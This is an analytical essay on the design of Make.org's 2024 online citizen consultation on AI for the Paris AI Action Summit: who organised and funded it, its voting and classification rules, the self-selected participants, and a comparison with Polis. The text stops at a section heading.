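# The design of Make.org's 2024 citizen consultation on AI for the Paris AI Action Summit

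## The summit, the organisers and their mandate

In autumn 2024, the French civic-technology organisation Make.org ran an online consultation on artificial intelligence for the AI Action Summit, an international meeting France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anyone could submit a short proposal answering a single question about how to shape AI for the public good, or vote on other people's proposals. A parallel call invited written contributions from academics and civil society organisations. Make.org's co-organisers were Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, The Future Society and the French Digital Council.

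The Paris summit was the third of its kind, after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. In *AI Action Summit* (2025), the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs presented the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, as building on both. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described a shift in emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. Five days before the summit opened, Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the event, told deputies that it had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025).

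Five thematic envoys worked with Bouverot, one for each work track: Public Interest AI, Future of Work, Innovation and Culture, Trust in AI, and Global Governance. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the five working groups had more than 700 members from public bodies, companies, research and NGOs, and were responsible for developing the summit's outcomes. Ideas from the public would have had to reach these groups to change those outcomes.

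### What kind of exercise it was

In Make.org's usual format, people propose ideas and vote on those of others for two months, and Make.org then analyses the contributions to identify priorities. Groupe SOS (2025) described this format when Make.org was preparing another consultation on AI, for France alone. For the summit, Make.org asked the public, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* It used this question as the title of a project page (2024), a voting page (2024), a final report (2024) and a results page. On the project page, Make.org also said that it always looks for common ground because it believes change in society can only come from ideas people share.

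Anyone may join an open consultation, so its participants select themselves. For an opinion poll, the pollster chooses a sample that resembles a population closely enough to estimate what that population thinks. For a citizens' assembly, the organisers draw members by lot, and the members hear evidence and debate with one another before making recommendations. Organisers can also combine methods, as in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, which includes an assembly held in November 2025 and a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland.

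Missions Publiques, which specialises in citizen participation, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also used the Paris summit to launch a global coalition. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* presents this as the start of a continuous worldwide consultation on AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, the coalition wants to bring ordinary citizens together to learn and discuss, in groups that reflect their country's population in age, gender and education.

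Make.org's consultation neither sampled its participants nor had them deliberate. On the voting page, Make.org asked people to submit proposals, vote and share the link with friends. The organisers called this an "interactive online debate", but that term overstates the debate involved, since nobody had to hear an expert or answer an objection before taking part.

Self-selection can badly skew the results of an open consultation. CIANum, which has since replaced the French Digital Council, one of the organisers, ran an open consultation on digital technology that drew 6,122 respondents. CIANum's *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* reports that 45% of them were managers and senior professionals and 0.4% were manual workers. More respondents would not have corrected this, because a large self-selected group can be just as lopsided as a small one. Percentages from Make.org's vote likewise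 describe only the people who took part, and they carry no margin of error that would extend them to the French population, let alone the world. An open consultation can, however, bring in ideas that the people drafting the questions had not thought of, which a poll mostly can't.

### The organisers and their backers

Sciences Po, a Paris social sciences university, took part through its Technology and Global Affairs Innovation Hub. The AI & Society Institute is a joint venture of the École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL), Paris Dauphine University, PSL University and an association. ENS-PSL's *AI and Society Institute* lists the institute's missions as reflection on public policy, public debate, awareness-raising and support for research, and the consultation as one of its projects.

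These two of the five organisers were linked through Constance de Leusse. Renaissance Numérique (2024) lists her as executive director of the Sciences Po hub in October 2024. The launch notice, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024), describes her as an incoming executive director with ties to both Sciences Po and the institute. She later spoke about the results at a public morning event on AI at the CESE, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council. The programme listed her affiliation as Sciences Po, but the record of the event, the Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, gives it as the École normale supérieure.

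The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, led the expert strand. The French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, or CNNum) advised the government on digital policy and in 2024 had started the Café IA, a series of local public discussions about AI. The launch notice lists CNNum among the organisations behind the consultation but mentions no separate task for it. Axel Dauchez, president and co-founder of Make.org, said that it was putting its platform at the service of scientists, civil society and citizens. Make.org and Sciences Po also worked together outside the consultation. Sorbonne University's *AI & Democracy* announces a research programme on generative AI for democracy that they launched with Sorbonne University and the CNRS, the French national research centre.

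Companies supported the consultation with money or help in kind. The launch notice acknowledges support from the insurer AXA and Capgemini Invent, part of the consulting group Capgemini. Make.org's project page lists a third supporter, Fathom, but gives no sums. On the results page, one of the most controversial proposals, in favour of training people to use AI at work, appears under the name "Axa", though the name alone does not establish that the insurer wrote it. Of those who voted on the proposal, 45% agreed and 38% disagreed.

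A more important connection was to the summit itself, through Bouverot, who coordinated its preparation. She chairs the board of ENS-PSL and sits on the steering committee of the AI & Society Institute, according to ENS-PSL. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a press release of 29 November, already gives her title as special envoy, and the AI Action Summit's press kit describes a dedicated team at work for almost a year before February 2025, which would cover the whole consultation. However, the ENS-PSL page, last updated on 15 October 2025, gives no starting date for either of her roles, so it does not show whether she already sat on the steering committee when the vote opened.

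Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for Public Interest AI, was also linked to the institute, which lists him among the experts who supported it during its launch phase.

If the roles did overlap, the person leading the summit's preparations also helped govern one of the bodies that would report to the preparatory team. This would probably have made it easier for that body to get a hearing. It would also have left less distance between the people collecting the public's views and the people receiving them, which bears on whether the consultation can be called independent. Nothing here suggests that Bouverot or Tisné influenced the vote or its analysis.

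### What the organisers promised

In their launch notice, the consultation's organisers said that they were acting "in partnership with the French Presidency". They also promised to publish a summary of the contributions and present it to the summit's organisers in December 2024. Make.org told participants on its project page, and again in the final report, that it would analyse their proposals and votes and present them to the summit's working groups. The working groups were a slightly better audience than the summit's organisers, since their members were drafting the outcomes.

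The organisers promised to let the public be heard, but did not say that anyone at the summit would reply to the proposals, explain why an idea had failed, or adopt the ideas that won. Their spokespeople made similarly limited claims. Dauchez wanted to give people "a voice at the AI Summit", and Nicolas Moës, executive director of The Future Society, said that leaders "need to consider public opinion and ideas". Make.org went further only on the voting page, where it told visitors that the more votes a proposal received, the more likely it was to produce "a real change in society". Because the consultation had no agreed route from votes to decisions, this claim encouraged people to vote but was hardly part of the mandate.

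The five organisers cannot fairly be blamed for not promising adoption, because they had no authority over the summit and France itself had to reach agreement with other governments. But the French state could have committed to saying publicly which ideas it had taken up and which it had not, without binding any other country. Such a reply would also have let participants tell whether anyone had used their work.

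No public statement by the Élysée, the French presidency, appears to set out the terms of the partnership. The closest is the AI Action Summit's press kit. Macron's opening editorial does not mention the consultation, and neither does Bouverot's introduction, which says the summit team sought the views of 800 companies and civil society organisations. The consultation appears eleven pages after the introduction, in a list of ways people could help prepare the summit, alongside a call for projects and a series of technical challenges. The entry credits the five organisers by name and reports "several thousand contributions". It does not use the word "partnership" or make any commitment about what would happen to the contributions.

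The state acknowledged the consultation as one channel among several. The organisers' side described a closer link. ENS-PSL calls the consultation "official", and The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* says it took place in partnership with the summit. These descriptions may well be accurate, since the press kit does endorse the consultation. But neither side wrote that the presidency commissioned it or was obliged to respond to it, and the phrase "in partnership with the French Presidency" does not establish either.

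### Two strands and their dates

The consultation had two strands. In the citizen strand, people submitted proposals and voted on Make.org's platform. In the expert strand, academics, research institutes and civil society organisations sent written contributions on the summit's main themes. The Future Society counts more than 200 contributors to the expert strand, from five continents, including people from unions and scientific organisations. Civil society could take part in either strand, since the launch notice lists it under both. Participants could write in English or French.

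The public voted on the proposals on Make.org's platform, which had little room for argument, but not on the written contributions, which could set out reasons, conditions and a mechanism. The Future Society's summary combines the two strands and attributes to "the consultation" strong support for, among other things, a report card on AI companies' commitments. Make.org's final report, which covers only the citizen strand, does not include a report card among the popular ideas. The idea may have come from the experts, in which case the support for it did not come from the some 11,000 voters.

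The organisers published several calendars, and they do not agree.

| Where the dates appear | Opening | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notice | 18 September | 15 November |
| Project page | 16 September | 28 October |
| Voting page, while open | 18 September | 24 days remaining |
| Final report | 16 September | 4 November |
| Results page | 18 September | 4 November |

The better-supported opening date is 18 September, which appears in the public announcement and on the platform, both during and after the vote. Make.org's report gives 16 September, a Monday exactly six weeks before Monday 28 October, which suggests a plan made in whole weeks. Make.org probably copied the planned date into its report, though it may instead have put the site online two days before announcing it.

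The vote closed on 4 November, a week later than planned. Make.org gives no reason for the extension, but a shortage of votes may explain it. With 24 days to go, the voting page showed 21,278 votes against a target of 100,000. That was on 4 October if the countdown ran to the planned close, or 11 October if it ran to the actual one. Either way, Make.org had about a fifth of the votes it wanted after two or three weeks. The final total was well over the target.

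The organisers gave 15 November as the end of the whole consultation, but it was almost certainly the deadline for the expert strand. The Institut français' *Call for academic papers* (2024) gives the same day as the final deadline for papers, eleven days after Make.org had stopped taking votes. The call adds to the confusion by including citizens in its intended audience. Someone who relied on either notice could have tried to vote after the citizen strand had closed. Make.org dated its report 21 November, and the organisers planned to present both strands together on 9 December at the OECD's headquarters in Paris.

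## The question and the rules for proposals and votes

Make.org asked participants, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?", and gave them no list of options to choose from. Participants therefore set the agenda themselves, but they never had to rank ideas or say what they would give up to get them. The same person could vote for a proposal to ban AI and for a proposal to use it in hospitals.

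The question assumed that AI would continue to develop. On the project page, Make.org asked how to make AI an opportunity for everyone and how to guard against its abuse, and asked for help deciding "how we want AI to develop". Participants who did not want it to develop had to reject that premise, and the moderators allowed them to do so. A proposal that "AI should be banned outright" went to the vote, and Make.org's analysts later grouped 14 proposals under the heading "Stop the use of AI". The wording may still have discouraged some opponents of AI from answering.

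Make.org's French home page, *Réinventer l'engagement pour un avenir plus résilient*, gives the French question as "Quelles sont vos idées pour mettre l'IA au service de l'intérêt général ?", or roughly "What are your ideas for putting AI at the service of the general interest?" It has no equivalent of the English word "shaping", so it leans towards finding good uses for AI, while the English question invites people to change the technology. *Intérêt général* is also a stock term in French law and politics for what the state exists to serve, so the French question may have prompted more ideas about public services. The largest group of proposals, 56 of them, concerned administrative procedures, but Make.org does not break that group down by language.

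### Submitting, moderating and voting

Make.org's general *terms of service* (2023), which predate the consultation by eighteen months, allowed only people with an account to submit a proposal. Each proposal had to begin with "We should" and contain at most 140 characters. Make.org does not seem to have enforced either rule strictly. Some proposals on the results page begin with "We need to", "AI should" or "AIs must", and the one under the name "Axa" has 187 characters in French. Translation may account for some of these exceptions.

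Moderators read each proposal before publishing it and aimed to answer within 48 hours. The terms ruled out duplicates, advertising, off-topic or frivolous proposals, anything that promoted or denigrated a party, organisation or public figure, and unlawful or hateful content. Moderators could correct spelling, but Make.org promised not to alter accepted proposals arbitrarily. If moderators rejected a proposal, its author received an email and could submit another proposal.

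For the AI consultation, Make.org validated 502 of the 575 proposals counted in its final report, or 87%, and gave no reasons for refusing the rest. It validated a smaller share, 985 of 1,611 proposals, or 61%, in a German consultation on disinformation described in its *Forum gegen Fakes. Gemeinsam für eine starke Demokratie* (2024). Without the reasons for refusal, it's impossible to tell whether the German proposals were worse or the moderators stricter.

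The terms also capped each person at 100 proposals per consultation. This limit was loose, since one participant who reached it would have supplied about a sixth of all submissions, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

Voting required no account. For each proposal, a participant clicked to agree, disagree or cast a blank vote, which Make.org counted as neutral. Participants could then add a qualifier, and the results page lists "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" and "Nonsense!". In *Consultation citoyenne* (2020), the report on an earlier French consultation about life after Covid-19, the corresponding labels were *Coup de cœur*, *Réaliste*, *Banalité* and *Surtout pas !* The last means something like "Anything but that!" and expresses strong opposition, whereas "Nonsense!" dismisses a proposal as silly. If Make.org kept the French labels in 2024, people voting in French and in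 English chose from slightly different reactions.

It is also unclear how much the qualifiers mattered. Make.org says on the results page that its algorithm takes them into account when classifying ideas, but the thresholds in the final report refer only to votes in favour, against and neutral. Make.org has published no weights that would reconcile the two accounts.

### Which proposals each visitor saw

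The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, or about ten each. The site had 502 proposals, so the average participant voted on about 2% of them, and the results depended heavily on how the platform chose which proposals to show each person.

Make.org does not appear to have published its rule for choosing which proposals each visitor sees. In its terms, it declines to guarantee how often a proposal appears or how many people see it. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026) note in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* that Make.org shows users a small selection that differs from person to person, but they do not explain how it makes the selection. While the vote was open, the voting page also invited visitors to vote on "popular proposals" or to choose between "controversial" ones, which gave proposals that had already attracted attention another way to get more.

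Janssens and Van De Putte studied platforms that present proposals as long lists, and they think many of their findings apply to other formats. If a platform shows the oldest or newest proposals first, a proposal's success depends partly on when it was submitted. If it shows the most approved first, a large, like-minded group can push everyone else's proposals down the list, and early leaders stay ahead because people see them most. Random order avoids both problems, but it gives participants no way to bring a good proposal to more people's attention, and some proposals still get more exposure by luck. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested these effects on such platforms, and they infer them partly from research on search engines, where most people look no further than the first page.

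The danger is a little different for Make.org because its thresholds use percentages rather than totals. Showing a proposal to more people does not by itself raise the share who agree with it. Order can still affect the result if different kinds of people see different proposals, or if visitors are more likely to agree with a proposal already labeled popular on the site.

The French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), argues in a report on civic technology that such design choices are not neutral and that people's trust in the results depends on them. *Reducing the Burden of Decision in Digital Democracy Applications*, a comparison of six other participation platforms, explains why the choices are hard to avoid. The more people can propose, the more everyone else has to read, so designers add filters. Filters make participation manageable, but they also give power to whoever sets them,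 and users often have little control over how they are set. Make.org's character limit, moderation and selection of proposals are all filters, and it published rules for the first two.

### From votes to ideas

After the vote closed, Make.org sorted the validated proposals into four zones. It then applied stricter cut-offs in two of them, to remove borderline proposals before its analysts looked for common ideas. The final report gives these rules:

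| Zone | Share of votes needed | Stricter cut-off for forming ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Over 60% in favour | Over 63% in favour |
| Controversy | Under 60% in favour and over 15% against | Under 55% in favour and over 20% against |
| Rejected | Over 60% against | None: Make.org formed no ideas here |
| Low-frequency | Over 40% neutral | None: Make.org formed no ideas here |

The name "low-frequency" is confusing because it suggests that few people voted on the proposal. In the German report, Make.org called the same zone *unentschlossen*, "undecided", which fits the rule better. The zones also overlap. A proposal with 70% against it meets the tests for both controversy and rejection, and Make.org presumably gave rejection priority, though it does not say so.

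Analysts read the proposals that passed the cut-offs and grouped similar ones by hand into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ideas. The group sizes in the report add up to 189 proposals for the popular ideas and 171 for the controversial ones. If no proposal was counted twice, 142 of the 502 validated proposals (28%) contributed to neither list.

Nine of the 15 popular ideas in this consultation were based on fewer than a dozen proposals, and two were based on five. *The Power of Consensus*, Make.org's article about its method, gives a higher typical number, "dozens, even hundreds of proposals" per idea, and says this makes the result statistically reliable.

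Make.org sorted proposals by votes before grouping them by meaning, so closely related proposals could be split between popular and controversial ideas. "Gradually use AI to optimise public services" is a popular idea built from five proposals. "Streamline public administration management with AI" and "Facilitate administrative procedures with the help of AI" are controversial ideas built from a combined 70 proposals. The popular idea may really differ from the other two, since it stresses gradual change and a continuing role for humans. But anyone who read only the list of popular ideas would conclude that participants welcomed AI in public offices, when most of the grouped proposals on the subject had divided them.

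The share of proposals counted as popular also depends on the threshold. In the 2020 consultation, Make.org required at least 90 votes and 80% support, after weighting the votes by their qualifiers, and about 12% of validated proposals passed. In the AI consultation, 38% of validated proposals contributed to a popular idea. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the average proposal in 2020 received only about 90 votes and many must have failed for lack of votes alone. Still, it was clearly easier to qualify as "popular" in 2024, and the final report mentions no minimum number of votes.

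Chance could also decide whether a proposal near a cut-off counted at all. The average proposal in the AI consultation received about 240 votes. If the platform had shown proposals to participants at random, a proposal that 60% of all participants would have supported could easily have scored anywhere from 54% to 66%. Make.org excluded everything between 55% and 63% in favour, which made it unlikely that chance alone would turn a controversial proposal into a popular one.

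### Four cases

The results page lists 18 proposals as the most controversial. One of them, by a participant named Maryline, begins "We need to stop using AI". It drew 49% in favour and 39% against, leaving 12% neutral. It therefore meets the stricter cut-offs for a controversial proposal, which are under 55% in favour and over 20% against.

Paul proposed introducing AI management and decision-making tools in hospital administration to save money. By the same rule, this proposal is controversial, although 28% voted for it and 59% against. Make.org had told participants on the voting page that controversial proposals had received "as many positive votes as negative ones". Few of the 18 listed proposals fit that description, since only four had shares for and against within five points of each other, and nine had a gap of 15 points or more.

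Paul's proposal was also about a point short of the threshold for rejection. If it had reached that threshold, it would not have appeared in the results, because Make.org's final report does not list rejected proposals. Make.org's 2020 report did include examples of proposals that participants had strongly rejected. A list of AI uses that the public had rejected would have been useful to a summit promoting the adoption of AI.

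Some proposals fit none of the categories. For example, a hypothetical proposal with 55% in favour, 12% against and 33% neutral would be below the 60% in-favour threshold for the consensus zone, the 15% against threshold for controversial proposals, the 60% against threshold for rejected ones and the 40% neutral threshold for low-frequency ones. It would go uncategorised even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by more than four to one. The same is true of any proposal with 45% to 60% in favour, no more than 15% against and no more than 40% neutral.

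The rule for consensus sets no separate limit on opposition, so a proposal that counts towards a popular idea can have the same share of votes against it as one listed as controversial. For example, a proposal with 64% in favour, 36% against and no neutral votes would clear the stricter cut-off of 63% and count towards a popular idea. Jeannine's proposal to give AI a major role in judicial investigations also had 36% against, but Make.org listed it as controversial because 50% were in favour and the rest were neutral.

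### The case for consensus and the objections to it

Make.org has a political reason for seeking agreement. It argues in *The Power of Consensus* that European societies are polarised and distrust their institutions, and that consultations should move attention from what divides people to what unites them. It uses "consensus" to mean "shared intent", not universal agreement. Seeking consensus is sensible for a summit because officials who have to win over other governments can do more with an idea that few people oppose than with a detailed account of a disagreement.

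But a rule that accepts 36% opposition selects ideas with majority support, even if many people oppose them. Make.org could have come closer to its aim of finding ideas that few people oppose by also capping votes against at, say, 15%, the figure it already used to mark the start of controversy.

The results only partly support the idea that a search for agreement favours vague proposals, which offer little to object to. Some popular ideas are very general, such as defining AI's role in society better, but others are fairly concrete, such as labelling AI-generated content. One of the vaguest proposals on the site, to "build confidence in AI" and make it an ethical tool for everyone, drew 53% against and 32% in favour. Participants seem to have responded at least as much to whether a proposal was cautious or enthusiastic about AI as to how precise it was.

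The lack of deliberation is a more serious problem. In 140 characters, an author can say what should happen but has little room to say who would pay, what exceptions to allow or what to do if it goes wrong. People who voted to stop using AI may have meant chatbots in schools or every system in every hospital, but their votes look identical. The terms let authors ask Make.org to delete a proposal but set out no way to amend one after hearing an objection. A vote therefore records a first reaction to a sentence, which is useful if someone then works out what the sentence would involve.

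Make.org's method works much better as the first stage of a longer process than it does alone. In the German consultation, Make.org's partners convened a citizens' assembly of 120 people, who used the online proposals to draw up recommendations. The wider public then gave feedback on the assembly's ideas and voted on its leading recommendations. The process was planned to run from January to September 2024. The Paris organisers had less than five months between opening the consultation and the summit, and they did not add an assembly.

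### How Polis treats the same kind of vote

Polis, an open-source platform first developed in 2012, is the natural comparison. Taiwan has used it to debate the regulation of Uber, among other things. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others, one at a time (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Make.org works in much the same way up to this point, but the two platforms use the votes differently.

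Make.org adds up the votes on each proposal separately. Polis also looks at how each person voted across many statements. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills the gaps with each statement's average. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike tend to be close together, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees with a given statement:

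P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

Multiplying these probabilities across all the groups gives a score that Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. The score is high only if every group tends to agree.

Suppose Polis has divided the 100 voters on the constructed 64/36/0 proposal into a group of 64 and a group of 36. If everyone in the larger group agrees and everyone in the smaller one disagrees, the proposal's Polis score is 65/66 × 1/38, or about 0.03. If instead 41 of the 64 and 23 of the 36 agree, the total is still 64 in favour and 36 against, but the score is 42/66 × 24/38, or about 0.40. Make.org would class the proposal as popular in both cases, whereas Polis would rank it far lower in the first case. The Polis score is therefore more suitable for an organisation that wants to find what unites a divided society.

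Small and colleagues, who include Polis's developers, have also published the formula that the platform uses to order statements. A statement is more likely to appear if many people agree with it, few pass on it, it helps to tell the opinion groups apart, or it is new. The factor for novelty starts at 9 for a statement with no votes and falls to 2 after 15 votes, which gives statements submitted late a chance to be seen. The formula still favours statements that people already like, but anyone can check by how much. People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents it as a model for explaining how a participation platform works.

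Polis would still have had some of the Paris consultation's weaknesses. Its statements are also short, and participants vote on them without having to argue a case. The opinion groups it identifies depend on statistical choices. It also needs enough votes from each person to place them on its opinion map, so it drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. Make.org's participants averaged only about ten votes each, so many may have fallen below that threshold, and about 98% of the possible participant-proposal pairs had no vote. To identify opinion groups with any confidence, Make.org would have had to persuade people to vote on many more proposals or put fewer proposals to the vote.

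## Who took part and how global it was

Make.org beat its target of 100,000 votes by about a fifth. It counted 11,661 participants, but they may not all have been different people. Make.org does not define "participant" in its final report, and because voting required no account, it may have counted devices or browsers. In that case, someone who voted on both a phone and a laptop could be counted twice, and a couple sharing a computer would be counted once.

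The final report counts 575 submitted proposals, which is consistent with the project page's "more than 570", but the results page gives 649 without explanation. Late submissions are an unlikely reason, since Make.org finished the report more than two weeks after the vote closed. Make.org's results pages and reports don't always differ, either. For its 2025 consultation on AI in France, the results page, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), and the report, *Dialogue national IA* (2025), both give 1,025 proposals. The extra 74 proposals in the 2024 count may be duplicates or test entries that someone later removed, but this is a guess. The final report's figures are safer to use because they separate submitted proposals from validated ones.

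The great majority of participants only voted on proposals that other people had written. If every proposal had a different author, one participant in twenty submitted one, or one in eighteen using the higher count of proposals, and the share is lower if anyone submitted more than one. According to the Conseil national du numérique, Constance de Leusse said at the CESE event in February 2025 that more than 11,000 participants had shared their worries, desires and hopes. That figure includes the people who only voted.

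Participants cast only about ten votes each on average. The voting page presented a sequence of 15 cards, so this average suggests that many people went through most of one sequence and left. Two other consultations listed on Make.org's home page, *Engage for change*, had similar averages of 11 and 12 votes per participant. The 2025 French consultation had almost three times as many participants as the summit consultation but fewer votes in total, about three per participant.

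### The rise in October

Make.org received 82% of its votes after the voting page showed 24 days remaining. The pace rose from about 1,300 votes a day to 3,200 if that countdown ran to the planned close, or from about 900 to 4,200 if it ran to the actual close.

Votes rose almost sixfold between that point and the close, while proposals rose less than threefold, from 238. Late arrivals were probably even less likely than early ones to submit proposals. Advertising, press coverage or a mailing from one of the partners could produce this pattern by bringing in many people who vote on a few proposals and leave. Make.org does not describe in its report how it recruited participants, or mention an advertising campaign in its launch notice.

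This gap is important because the recruitment method helps determine who takes part. An email to staff at AXA or Capgemini, which both supported the consultation, would have attracted a different crowd from an invitation to people who attend public debates on AI. There is no evidence that either was sent. If most votes came through one or two channels, the results could largely reflect those channels' audiences.

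One advantage of the late rise was that the earliest proposals had less of a head start than the consultation's length would suggest, because most of the voting took place after early October.

### Age and gender

Make.org published age and gender figures under the heading "participation", but they are shares of votes. It compared the ages with population figures from INSEE, the French national statistics office. The table adds the votes from the 2025 French consultation.

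| Age | Votes, summit consultation | Votes, 2025 French consultation | French population aged 16 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 21% | 26% |

People aged 55 to 64 cast 24% of the votes, although they make up 16% of the population. Those aged 35 to 44 cast 8%, about half their 15% share of the population. In 2025 this younger group's share of the votes matched its share of the population, so Make.org's platform does not always put off people of that age. Their low share in the summit consultation may be due to how people heard about it.

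Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%. The split was more balanced than in 2025, when men cast 57% and women 41%.

A group's share of the votes can differ a lot from its share of the participants. The 4% from non-binary participants comes to about 4,850 votes. That could be around 470 people casting the average number of votes, or fewer than 50 people each voting on 100 proposals. The over-55s cast more than half of all votes but may have been a minority of participants, if they had more time and voted on more proposals. Make.org doesn't explain how it learned the age and gender of people who could vote without an account. If only some of them gave these details, the percentages describe only those people.

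The age skew could have affected the results, though probably not by much on its own. Suppose 70% of votes from people aged 55 and over, and 50% of votes from younger people, favoured a proposal. With the older group casting 53% of the votes, the proposal would score 60.6% and enter Make.org's consensus zone. If the older group cast 42%, its share of the French population, the proposal would score 58.4% and miss the zone. A pollster would normally correct for this by giving more weight to the votes of under-represented groups, but Make.org mentions no such weighting in its report.

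The larger problem, which weighting by age would not have solved, is that people with strong feelings about AI were presumably more likely to take part at any age. Make.org published nothing on participants' education, occupation or use of AI. It did report that citizens submitted 90% of the proposals, and academics and civil society the rest. CNIL (2023) asks what value decision-makers should give to online contributions when not everyone takes part, and points out that people's opinions depend partly on their social and geographical situation. Make.org published almost nothing about participants' social situation and nothing about where they lived.

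### How far it was global

The title of the launch notice invited people "Around the World" to take part, and The Future Society later wrote of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts "worldwide". Its count of five continents covers only the experts, not the voters on Make.org's platform.

Neither Make.org's final report nor The Future Society's summary of the joint report on the two strands gives a breakdown by country. Make.org may well have been able to produce one, since it had some way of locating voters a year later, though it may not have used it in 2024. For the 2025 consultation, it published each French region's share of votes beside that region's share of the population, and most matched to within about a percentage point.

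People could take part only in English or French, which excluded most of the world's population, although both languages have speakers on every continent. Make.org's site has menus in other languages, but on a version of the results page with Hungarian menus, the question, the ideas and nearly all the proposals are in English. The Portuguese edition of the home page, *Together, we can change society for the better*, also shows the AI question in English, beside a consultation about reinventing Europe whose question is in Portuguese. Make.org could evidently put a question into more languages when a consultation called for it. The Hungarian and Portuguese editions show the same 11,661 participants as the English one, so these are totals for the whole consultation and do not show how many people took part in each country.

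The limited evidence suggests that participants came mainly from France. Most of the 18 proposals listed as the most controversial appear under names common in France, such as Maryline, Jeannine and Gégé, and two are still in French on the English page. This is weak evidence, since people in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and parts of Africa have French names too, and the 18 are not a random sample of the 502. Make.org's choice of INSEE for comparison is stronger evidence that it expected a mainly French public, because the world's population is much younger than France's and the comparison would make little sense for a global consultation.

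The final report also seems written for French readers. Its commentary on education warns that France is "lagging behind" in training teachers to use AI, and its commentary on work discusses the France 2030 investment plan. Several popular ideas call for European rules or standards. The consultation was global in who could take part, but the participants were probably mostly French. A substantial number may still have come from elsewhere, and the published figures are not enough to work out the French share.

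### What the participants' answers can show

Self-selection matters much less for the ideas themselves, since a proposal can be useful even if its author is untypical. Participants suggested an oath for people who use AI, an international virtual laboratory to test AI security, and regular reports on AI modelled on those of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Some gave reasons despite the character limit, such as Gégé, who wanted to ban AI because it "destroys jobs and creates misery". Officials could consider these proposals and reasons without knowing how many people agreed with them.

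The percentages are harder to use. People who fear AI may have been more likely than people who are indifferent to it to vote on Maryline's proposal to stop using AI, or less likely. The published data do not show which, so the 49% in favour cannot be corrected for this.

Differences between proposals are somewhat more reliable than the percentages themselves. Support was 86% for monitoring AI's expansion and defining its role better, but only 28% for Paul's proposal for AI management tools in hospitals. If roughly similar people saw both, a bias in who took part would have to be very large to reverse that order. Make.org has not disclosed its rule for showing proposals, so it is hard to be sure that similar people saw both.

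The 2025 consultation offers a partial check. Keeping humans in control and in charge of decisions won 85% support in that consultation, and regulating AI internationally won 78%, compared with 85% for the corresponding idea a year earlier. A proposal to hand over every possible task in public services to AI divided participants, with 36% in favour and 44% against. In the summit consultation, a proposal to use AI as a "cost killer" in public administration had drawn 40% in favour and 44% against. These similarities make it less likely that the earlier results were due to who happened to visit the site that autumn. They don't show that the French public agrees, because participants in both consultations chose to take part and voted on the same company's platform.

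Axel Dauchez told the audience at the CESE that Make.org had found many points of agreement among participants, although one might have expected few among people with such different levels of understanding and experience. That would be striking in a representative group, but these participants were self-selected, so they may have agreed partly because similar people chose to take part. Make.org published no measure of how much they knew about AI.

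### The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI

The coalition that Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched at the summit planned to choose its participants much more carefully. ENS-PSL's *Lancement de la Coalition mondiale pour une gouvernance inclusive de l'IA* (2025) dates the launch to the summit's second day. In Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* (2025), two members of Missions Publiques described a plan to bring together 10,000 people from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, with each country's group matching its population. Some would take part in local dialogues and others in a global deliberative poll, in which people answer questions after learning about and discussing a subject.

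The coalition planned to include 10,000 people, slightly fewer than Make.org's 11,661. The plan's advantage was in how the coalition would select participants and what they would do before giving an opinion. But 10,000 people split evenly would be only about 100 per country, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points for each country's results. An estimate of world opinion would also have to give India far more weight than Iceland. And people who accept an invitation to spend hours discussing AI may differ from those who decline, even when their age and education match.

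The founders had some experience at this scale. In 2017, Missions Publiques started a project on the future of the internet that involved more than 5,500 people in 77 countries. Stanford's first global deliberative poll drew more than 6,300 people from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The French, Swiss and British governments backed the coalition, as did more than 80 civil society organisations and companies.

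Progress since then looks slow. Before the launch, the founders had presented a timeline for 2024 and 2025 at an event hosted by 1014, a New York venue, so the schedule may already have slipped by the time of the summit. Missions Publiques reports only one activity as complete, an assembly of about 70 students organised by the École normale supérieure and Yale University. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on AI regulation that the lab held in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared their answers with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion, but the poll covered only one country. By early December 2026, with less than a month of the planned period left, the coalition does not appear to have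 published any results from its 10,000-person programme.

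## How the results reached the summit

Make.org finished its report on the citizen strand on 21 November 2024, less than twelve weeks before the summit. The organisers then combined its results with written contributions from more than 200 experts in a joint report, *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The joint report set out five priority areas and 15 deliverables that they wanted the summit to launch or agree. In December they shared it with the summit's envoys and the working groups drafting the outcomes, so any influence depended mainly on this step.

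### What participants supported

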